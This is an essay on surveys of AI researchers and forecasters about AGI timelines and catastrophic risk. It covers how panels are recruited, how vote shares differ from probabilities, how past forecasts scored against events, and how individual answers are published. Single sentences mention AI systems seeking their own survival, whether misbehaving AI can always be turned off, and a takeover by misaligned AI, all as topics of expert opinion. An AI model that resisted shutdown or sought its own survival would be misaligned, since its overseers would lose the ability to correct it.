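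Even Ben could reasonably have answered 0%, if he took the question to be about the most likely result. The critic made this point with the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. If a survey asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted, a respondent's answer should differ from the probability they give to an eruption. Someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%.

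One of the report's authors defended the design in the comments. Nobody can objectively establish which of three loosely drawn scenarios best fits the world, so the institute plans to treat the panel's later verdict as the correct answer, which allows it to reward accurate predictions. That is a sensible reason to ask about the vote, but a share of votes is still not a probability. The same author accepted a separate criticism that the institute should have included the words "best matching" when it reported the results. Those words matter because a respondent who expects almost no progress still has to pick the slow scenario as the closest option.

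The critic explained the problem with vote shares in more detail on 20 November, and another forum user, titotal, raised it with the institute. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

The corrected sentence is accurate but much less interesting, because it is a forecast of the opinions of a particular set of people. If sceptics tire of the monthly surveys and leave the panel before 2030, the share choosing rapid progress will rise even if AI systems have not improved. Respondents therefore had to predict both who would still be on the panel and what AI would be able to do.

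The critic also complained that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress and that none of the three describes stagnation, which might raise everyone's expectations. The report's author replied that some people believe the opposite, that the slow scenario has already arrived. Either reaction is possible, and only a second version of the question with different scenarios could show how much the choice of scenarios matters. The author said LEAP includes tests for this kind of effect.

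### Recruiting by several routes

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited around 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and participants in ERA, an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge with which he was affiliated.

To qualify, people needed either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. Elsewhere, Field gives the requirement as graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience, which would admit a master's student who has neither published nor worked. Either version admits so many people that the rule did little to shape the sample. The sample depended mainly on whom Field wrote to, and most of the safety researchers came from the one fellowship.

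Field's survey included very few safety researchers. He puts them at 9.3% of the 111 respondents, which would be about ten people. But all nine average ratings he prints for this group are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they almost certainly come from seven people. At least four of the seven had probably been ERA fellows.

Their opinions were very different from everyone else's. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics gave it 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. For the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71, in the same order.

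Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with seven people, but they describe one group of fellows more reliably than they describe safety researchers as a whole. Field's main finding is that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, and he concludes that people who want to communicate about safety should start by explaining those concepts. But a safety fellowship attracts people who are already worried and then teaches them the vocabulary, so recruiting there helps to produce a link between knowledge and worry whether or not learning the concepts changes anyone's mind.

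### Experts who rate only what they know

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treated expertise as specific to each risk. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, covering 24 risks, from privacy loss to weapons development. Each expert declared which risks they knew about and judged the severity of only those, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. In a Delphi study, people answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 stayed for all three rounds.

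Panel members needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included those at AI research labs, think tanks and government AI agencies, and university posts focused on AI risk or governance. The organisers recruited by emailing people from a database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing a self-nomination form and using their professional networks.

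The organisers could track responses only for people invited from the database or nominated by colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 include everyone who took part through these routes, the other 109 people, or 40% of the panel, put themselves forward or came through the organisers' networks, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists AI risk staff from financial services and other large companies, specialists from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, national policymakers and professors. Many of these people work on the harms of AI professionally.

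It makes sense for experts to stick to their own subjects, because someone who studies online fraud may know nothing about biological weapons. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge two likely biases. Experts who nominate themselves for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and they may be especially worried about the risk they chose to specialise in.

The bias towards one's own specialism could also distort the ranking of risks. When each risk is rated by its own specialists, a higher estimate might mean that the risk is greater or that those specialists tend to give higher estimates. In the Delphi study, experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and gave competition between developers 16.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, but even if they didn't, differences between the two groups of raters could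 explain the whole gap.

(A "catastrophe" here could be a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. That is a far lower threshold than human extinction, so it would be a mistake to set these figures beside the medians of 5% and 10% from the AI Impacts surveys.)

On one question, every expert chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth, although it ranked only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' own fields may be more salient to them, or that the severity scale leaves out some of what worries them. The two questions are too different to show whether either explanation is right. If every expert had rated every risk and marked their own specialisms, the organisers could have compared specialists' ratings of each risk with those of the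 rest of the panel, but this would have made an already demanding survey much longer.

### Choosing by job or by a single paper

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) presents the views of foreign policy experts on how AI will affect the global order by 2035. Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal, who wrote it, do not explain how the council, an American think tank, chose the 350. Many of the questions suit these experts, such as those about governance, because they have spent their careers seeing how hard it is for states to agree. More than 80% expect the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expect domestic regulators and courts to keep up with the technology.

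The respondents are less well placed to judge who will be able to build the most advanced systems. On this question, 46% expect the ability to remain with a few actors, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens. Brandt and Segal attribute the split to two views of the technology. In one, AI keeps improving mainly through more data and computing power, so it stays expensive and concentrated. In the other, new algorithms or chips make powerful models cheap, so many more organisations can build them. Which of these happens is mostly a technical question, which diplomats may be informed about but are not experts on.

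The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* also selects by profession. It covers 111 national security experts and reports urgent concern about catastrophic risks. The institute ran the project in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Even if the respondents are sincere, the partner's known position gives readers more reason to ask who chose whom to invite.

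Cybernews, an online security publication, used a much looser rule when it polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll. Unlike AI Impacts, Cybernews also counted preprints, which authors can post online without peer review. Playtech and the French magazine Alliancy, in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nevertheless call the respondents "specialists".

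The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Two-thirds believed that AGI had arrived or would do so within five years, whereas the 2024 AI Impacts survey put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 50%.

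There are simpler explanations for the difference than the looser entry rule. Cybernews ran its poll almost two years later, after rapid progress in AI, and matching a well-trained person is a lower standard than HLMI. The sample is also small, so even if the 103 people were a random sample of researchers, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI was here or at most five years away, and 54 who thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 respondents, at least 68 + 54 − 103 = 19 must have held both views. They may have expected a breakthrough very soon, or they may not have compared their two answers.

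Surveys with quite different entry rules find similar doubts about current methods. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey in which over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it, and 19.4% of the Cybernews respondents considered current methods sufficient, although another 26.2% thought they might be. The questions are not equivalent, since a researcher could believe that scaling alone will fail but that a change within the same paradigm will work.

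Researchers can also doubt current methods without doubting AGI. In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) reported, 51% said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but the question gave no date.

### One kind of expert or several

The table applies the published entry rules to four imaginary people to show how little these definitions overlap. "AI research lab" in the Delphi study's rule is taken to mean a company or dedicated institute, not a university department.

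| Person | AI Impacts author list | Field's survey | 272-expert Delphi study | Cybernews poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student with one recent NeurIPS paper on image recognition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine learning professor who has never worked on risk | Only with a recent paper at one of the six venues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Think-tank analyst with two years in AI policy and no papers | No | No | Yes | No |
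| Engineer with three years at a leading AI company and no papers | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The engineer meets Field's conditions but probably wouldn't have heard about the survey without being one of his LinkedIn connections.

The argument for including several kinds of expert is that questions about AGI have several parts. The chance that AGI causes a catastrophe by some date is the chance that AGI arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes one. People who build AI systems know most about the first chance. The second depends on governments, markets and weapons as well as on AI systems, and people who study those subjects should know more about it than a researcher who works on image recognition. Superforecasters, unlike most researchers, have also practised the separate skill of turning such knowledge into sensible probabilities.

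In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The safety researchers knew the safety concepts better but were less familiar than the others with some concepts from ordinary machine learning. Surveying only one of these groups would therefore leave out knowledge that the other has.

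Supporters of a single narrow definition can reply that readers are able to check it, as they can with AI Impacts' author list. Saeri and colleagues define an expert more generally, as a person with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" related to AI harms. That leaves far more to judgement, which is presumably why they added minimum numbers of years and publications. A narrow rule also spares organisers from deciding how many economists should count for one engineer, a question with no correct answer.

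A broad definition of an expert can still be an advantage in a survey that aims only to describe what people are worried about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses what appears to be the survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which few named existential risk as their main concern. The respondents worked in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries. The University College London team behind the survey valued the answers as evidence of how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not as predictions.

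The problem of proportions becomes serious when organisers average the ratings of different kinds of expert. Suppose a panel consists only of academics and safety researchers who answer as Field's respondents did, and safety researchers make up a share s of it. The panel's average rating for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks would be 1.57s + 3.27(1 − s), where 3 is neutral.

| Safety researchers' share of the panel | Average rating | Apparent opinion of "experts" |
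|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.27 | People overstate the risks |
| 10% | 3.10 | People overstate the risks, slightly |
| 16% | 3.00 | Neutral |
| 30% | 2.76 | People do not overstate the risks |
| 50% | 2.42 | People do not overstate the risks, more firmly |

An organiser who knows roughly what each group thinks can therefore decide the result by choosing whom to invite. An organiser could also change the result by accident, since adding a safety fellowship's mailing list to a small author list might take the share past 16%. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the figures for safety researchers come from only seven people, but any two groups on opposite sides of neutral will have one.

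It is probably best to invite several kinds of expert, choose each kind by a rule that outsiders can check, and publish their results separately. LEAP's groups, with 68 to 119 members each, are large enough for this, but seven safety researchers are too few. Finding out what safety researchers think as a group would require recruiting far more of them, from more than one fellowship.

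## How researchers' forecasts have compared with events and with other forecasters

Grace and colleagues don't claim that the AI researchers they surveyed are expert forecasters, and warn that these researchers may also lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI progress. Enough forecasts by AI researchers can now be compared with events to partly test their forecasting skill.

### When practice improves judgement

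People's judgement tends to become reliable when similar situations keep recurring and they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Someone who forecasts an event that happens at most once in a career gets no such practice.

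Forecasting AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, is fairly similar to forecasting the weather. Scores often follow a trend, and a researcher who expected 60% and sees 80% a few months later can adjust the next forecast.

Researchers get almost no feedback on their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A researcher who answered "2061" in 2016 still doesn't know whether that was a good forecast. Even the arrival of AGI might not settle the matter, because researchers already disagree about whether it exists. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 22.3% of them said it did. Playtech reports a similar split over AI that speeds up its own development, with 26.2% saying it already existed and 35% expecting it to take between three and 25 years.

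In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions about AI. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a vague sense that a subfield was "hot". His Brier score was 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy, calculated as the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

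ESPAI also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues projected that rate forwards and got a median of 19 years until the respondent's area reaches human level, not far from the 24 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. But HLMI requires every area to reach human level, so its date should depend on the slowest areas, and the median across areas gives too early a date.

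### The 2016 forecasts, task by task

The 2016 ESPAI included 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. Respondents gave the dates by which they thought each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, as in the HLMI question. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers against events up to February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

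Outsiders can't observe what a lab could do if it chose to, so Levermore counted a task as feasible only if some AI system had publicly done it. He also allowed a year for a lab to do the work, and so scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. The verdicts in the table are his own.

| Task | Median years until a 50% chance | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
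| Beat humans at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Win at StarCraft | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | 5.5 | No |
| Get high marks for a high-school essay | 7 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as humans | 10 | Yes |
| Write good Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 10 | Yes |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | No |

Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long. He concluded that they did fairly well.

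Researchers predicted the total number of completed tasks well, but were much less accurate about which tasks would be completed. They gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by the end of the period, and only four were. Of the four that weren't, three were games and one was laundry. Of the 24 tasks they gave lower odds, six were done, and five of them involved speech, language or code. Researchers had expected too much from game playing and robotics and too little from language models, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

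A simple comparison shows how little the task-by-task detail contributed. Suppose someone had known only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done, and had given every task the same 28% chance. Ten tasks were done and 22 were not, so that person's score would have been

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 = 0.216,

which is almost the same as the researchers' score of 0.2125 before rounding. Levermore's method makes the researchers look a little worse than they should, because he rounded each probability down to the nearest one they had stated. Drawing straight lines between their three answers doesn't improve the result, though.

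Levermore's own test seems to contradict this. He randomly reassigned the researchers' dates to different tasks and got a much worse score of 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible reassignments is 0.27. The researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, but they were also too confident. They gave six tasks that were soon done only about a 10% chance, which worsened their score by nearly as much as their sense of the order had improved it.

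Some of the verdicts are also debatable. After readers objected, Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on AI explaining its moves in games, and the researchers' score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. In the LessWrong version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he explains that he didn't rescore the tasks when GPT-4 came out because that would have broken his rules, even though its capabilities seemed to have existed by his cut-off date. He may therefore have undercounted the feasible language tasks. If so, the researchers underestimated progress on language by even more than his figures suggest.

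### Errors in both directions

Researchers don't always move their forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with those from later rounds, and 15 had moved later. Part of this shift was unavoidable, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about most tasks. The organisers kept tasks in the survey even if AI could already do them, and asked how many years remained. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to do a task by 2019 and it did, respondents in 2023 still couldn't give a year before 2023. The forecast would appear to have slipped by at least four years, even though the original was right.

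Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. In both years, respondents expected the jobs of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable later than the 2016 respondents had, but expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable earlier.

The forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 2136 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, and Portfolio gives 2098 for the 2024 round. It's hard to think of any evidence from between 2016 and 2022 that would justify a 28-year delay. A more likely explanation is that few respondents have a firm opinion about an event a century away.

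### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Testing whether knowledge of AI improves forecasts requires researchers to answer the same questions as people who lack that knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made this kind of comparison with 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers.

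Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
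| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because better language models raise all four scores at once. It is therefore safer to treat them as a single surprise that favours the experts by perhaps two or three to one, rather than by the 65 to 1 or so that four independent results would give.

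The experts may have had an advantage on AI because people expect fast progress in the technology they work on, not because they understood AI better. On the tournament's climate technology questions, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Expecting fast progress was a better assumption for AI than for hydrogen in these years. There were too few questions to tell whether the experts' advantage on AI came from this optimism or from real insight.

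*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like falling from the middle of the group to the bottom 3%. Subject knowledge can't fully explain this gap, because the superforecasters, who weren't chosen for subject knowledge, beat the public by a similar margin. The tournament rewarded accuracy and ran for months, so effort may explain part of the gap.

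Individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Combining many answers, as ESPAI does, is therefore sensible, although it can't remove an error that most respondents share.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

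Experts underestimated AI again in LEAP, the institute's monthly panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The median expert had not expected that score until about five years later.

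A commenter on that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined, so the jump in the score exaggerates how far AI had advanced. This is a fair objection to using the score as a measure of ability, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the panellists were predicting the score.

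AI progress nearly overtook forecasts again in spring 2026. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. At the start of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the increase that panellists had expected by the end of the year had therefore appeared within three weeks of the survey's start.

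The superforecasters expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, earlier than the experts, who expected it by 2030, and the public, who expected it by 2037.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and then only slightly. When they predict "six months", he suggests reading it as six to 18 months. He says his own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow.

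If Todd is right, the people closest to frontier systems made the best forecasts over this period. But a correction that works for six-month forecasts may not work for longer ones. Multiplying by up to three adds up to a year to a six-month forecast and up to ten years to a five-year one. A group that always expects rapid progress will also seem most accurate in any period of rapid progress, as the hydrogen experts would have if the price of hydrogen had collapsed.

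Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of staff at Anthropic, where they carried out the research, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by then. These forecasts are more useful than most forecasts of when AGI will arrive because they can be checked fairly soon, although people may disagree about what counts as a Nobel-level discovery.

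### LEAP's AGI dates and their condition

In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for AGI and its median superforecaster gave 2047. These dates are for when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, if that happens at all. The institute had first asked for the probability that it would happen before 2100, and the median answer was 80% in both groups.

The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that it arrives before 2100, multiplied by the chance that it has arrived by that year if it does. For the median expert this gives 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2050. The experts' conditional dates also included a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which become 20% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, not 2050. (This is approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question need not have given the median answer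 to the other.)

Under the institute's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than human workers, so LEAP's dates neither confirm nor contradict those from AI Impacts.

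Superforecasters used to be much more sceptical than experts. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the domain experts gave 9%, though only five of those experts answered. The superforecasters gave about 20% for 2050, whereas their answers in LEAP imply 40% by 2047. The definitions differ, and the superforecasters may not be the same people, but they seem to have raised their estimates substantially.

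### Why benchmarks don't settle AGI dates

In Levermore's test, multiplying or dividing all the forecast times by 1.5 made the forecasts less accurate. If the same margin applied to the 24-year HLMI forecast from 2023, the 50% date would lie between 2039 and 2059. He warns against this kind of inference because accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be divided into the year when AI systems will master current tests and the number of years from then until AGI. Benchmark scores test only the first part. Two people might both correctly expect AI systems to master the tests in 2027, while one expects AGI three years later and the other thirty. Their AGI dates would be 27 years apart, and no benchmark result before 2027 would show who was right.

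The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, for a survey of forecasts for 2025. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
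|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

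(OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7% around the time people answered, so these two forecasts were less impressive than they look.)

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A good score on these questions therefore gives little reason to trust someone's AGI date. Epoch AI explains that people can expect late AGI because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly.

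The forecasters were also much less accurate on revenue and public concern than on most of the benchmarks. They expected revenue to grow about threefold in a year when it grew roughly sixfold, although the starting figure was a few months old, and they overestimated public concern. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on questions of this kind if AGI must be on sale or do paid work.

The 2022 tournament gives more direct evidence on long-term judgement. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. Forecasters' short-term records therefore probably won't help anyone choose between optimists and pessimists, at least until the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

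### Using forecasts that may be poor

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none seems especially reliable and that together they neither rule out AGI soon nor establish that it is coming. Unreliable expert forecasts are not evidence that AGI will come late, though sceptics sometimes treat them that way. A poor forecast can be wrong in either direction, and the recent errors on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates of progress.

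Changes in forecasts can show that events surprised researchers, even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which suggests that AI advanced faster in that year than researchers had expected. LEAP can show such changes more clearly because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In 2025 and 2026, its panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger rise would be expected if they had underestimated progress more than the experts had.

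Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. They compare this with military planning, where officials prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing on its probability. Forecasters don't need to get the median right for this purpose, but they must be able to tell plausible scenarios from fanciful ones. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A planner who ignored everything below 5% would have dismissed this scenario, which happened three years later.

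## How individual answers are published: named, numbered or pooled

Checking a forecaster's record requires that person's own answers, but surveys of AI researchers mostly publish medians and means. Averages also hide how far people disagree. If five researchers expect AGI in 2030 and five expect it in 2090, their mean date is 2060, which none of them believes. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) includes a chart with a separate line for each of 356 respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey. They were about half of the survey's 738 respondents, presumably those asked for years instead of probabilities. The chart shows wide disagreement, with some respondents giving very late dates and a few saying human-level AI would never exist.

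*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer heard more opposition to such views than expected.

Averages cause a further problem when readers combine the answers to two questions. Suppose a researcher gives a probability x that AGI will arrive by 2050, and a probability y that it will then cause a catastrophe. The researcher's probability for both is xy. Across all respondents,

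mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + cov(x, y),

where the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if people who expect AGI early also tend to be more worried about it. The table shows two imaginary surveys with identical averages.

| Survey | Half the respondents | The other half | Mean x | Mean y | Mean xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 80%, y = 30% | x = 20%, y = 2% | 50% | 16% | 12.2% |
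| B | x = 80%, y = 2% | x = 20%, y = 30% | 50% | 16% | 3.8% |

A reader who had only the averages would multiply 50% by 16% and get 8% for both surveys.

A real poll with this problem surveyed attendees of AGI-11, the 2011 conference in the same series as AGI-09. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed them two questions after the conference, and 60 of more than 200 replied. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and about 85% thought it would benefit humankind. So about nine people did not expect a benefit. The percentages don't show how many of those nine expected AGI before 2030, which could be anywhere from none to all.

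### Numbered participants at AGI-09

For AGI-09, Baum and colleagues published much more about each of their 21 participants. One chart shows each participant's range of dates for all four milestones. Another shows the probability each participant gave to a bad outcome, depending on who built the first machine to pass the Turing test. Participants have numbers instead of names and appear in the same order in both charts, so a reader can check whether the people who expected such machines soonest were also the most worried.

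Individual answers on risk show disagreement that an average for each developer would hide. Goertzel and colleagues report that only four participants gave the same probability for all three possible developers (an open-source project, the US military and a company). The rest thought it mattered who built the machine but disagreed about which developer was most dangerous. If half the participants fear the military most and half fear companies most, the two averages can be equal, as they would be if nobody thought the choice of developer mattered.

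Publishing individual answers also let an outside group, AI Impacts, notice in 2014 that Participant 17 seemed to mean something other than a 50% chance by "best guess". Everyone else's answers were consistent with a 50% chance. A table of medians would have hidden this difference. With the chart, anyone who distrusts Participant 17's answers can leave them out and see whether the result changes.

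The organisers disclosed participants' occupations only as totals for the whole group, but some occupations had a single member, which makes that person easier to recognise. In their magazine article, Goertzel and colleagues quote comments without names or participant numbers. One participant predicted that within thirty years computers could do the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers and programmers "for pennies an hour". Readers can't match this comment to a row in the charts, so they can't compare the participant's reasoning with their predicted dates.

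Müller and Bostrom call the survey "not anonymous", which is true of what the organisers knew, but someone reading the charts sees only numbers.

### Answers with names attached

The blogger Alexander Kruel published his interviewees' answers under their real names. He emailed researchers questions about AI and asked in the same message for permission to publish their replies on the community blog LessWrong. The series ran from 2011 to 2013, according to Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020). AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, while Kruel's own index, *Interview series on risks from AI*, lists 36, all by name.

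Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median dates for human-level AI were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The names help readers decide how much weight to give each person's answers, which they couldn't do from the medians alone. Kruel's list includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and several professors of AI, but also the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. A reader might discount Legg's answers because his company stood to gain from excitement about AI, and Carrier's because he doesn't work in the field.

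Named answers can also reach audiences beyond the original survey. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that the book quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson from these interviews. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, promoted Kruel's interview with its own Kristinn Thórisson and with John Laird. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* says the interview helped dispel "concerns and misconceptions" about AI. People who expect an employer to advertise their answers have a reason to think about how those answers will look, though there is no sign that either man adjusted his answers for publicity.

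Kruel accepted that he was asking experts to expose themselves by answering in public. In *Survey: Risks from AI*, he invited LessWrong's readers to answer the same questions publicly, because he thought it only fair that they do so too.

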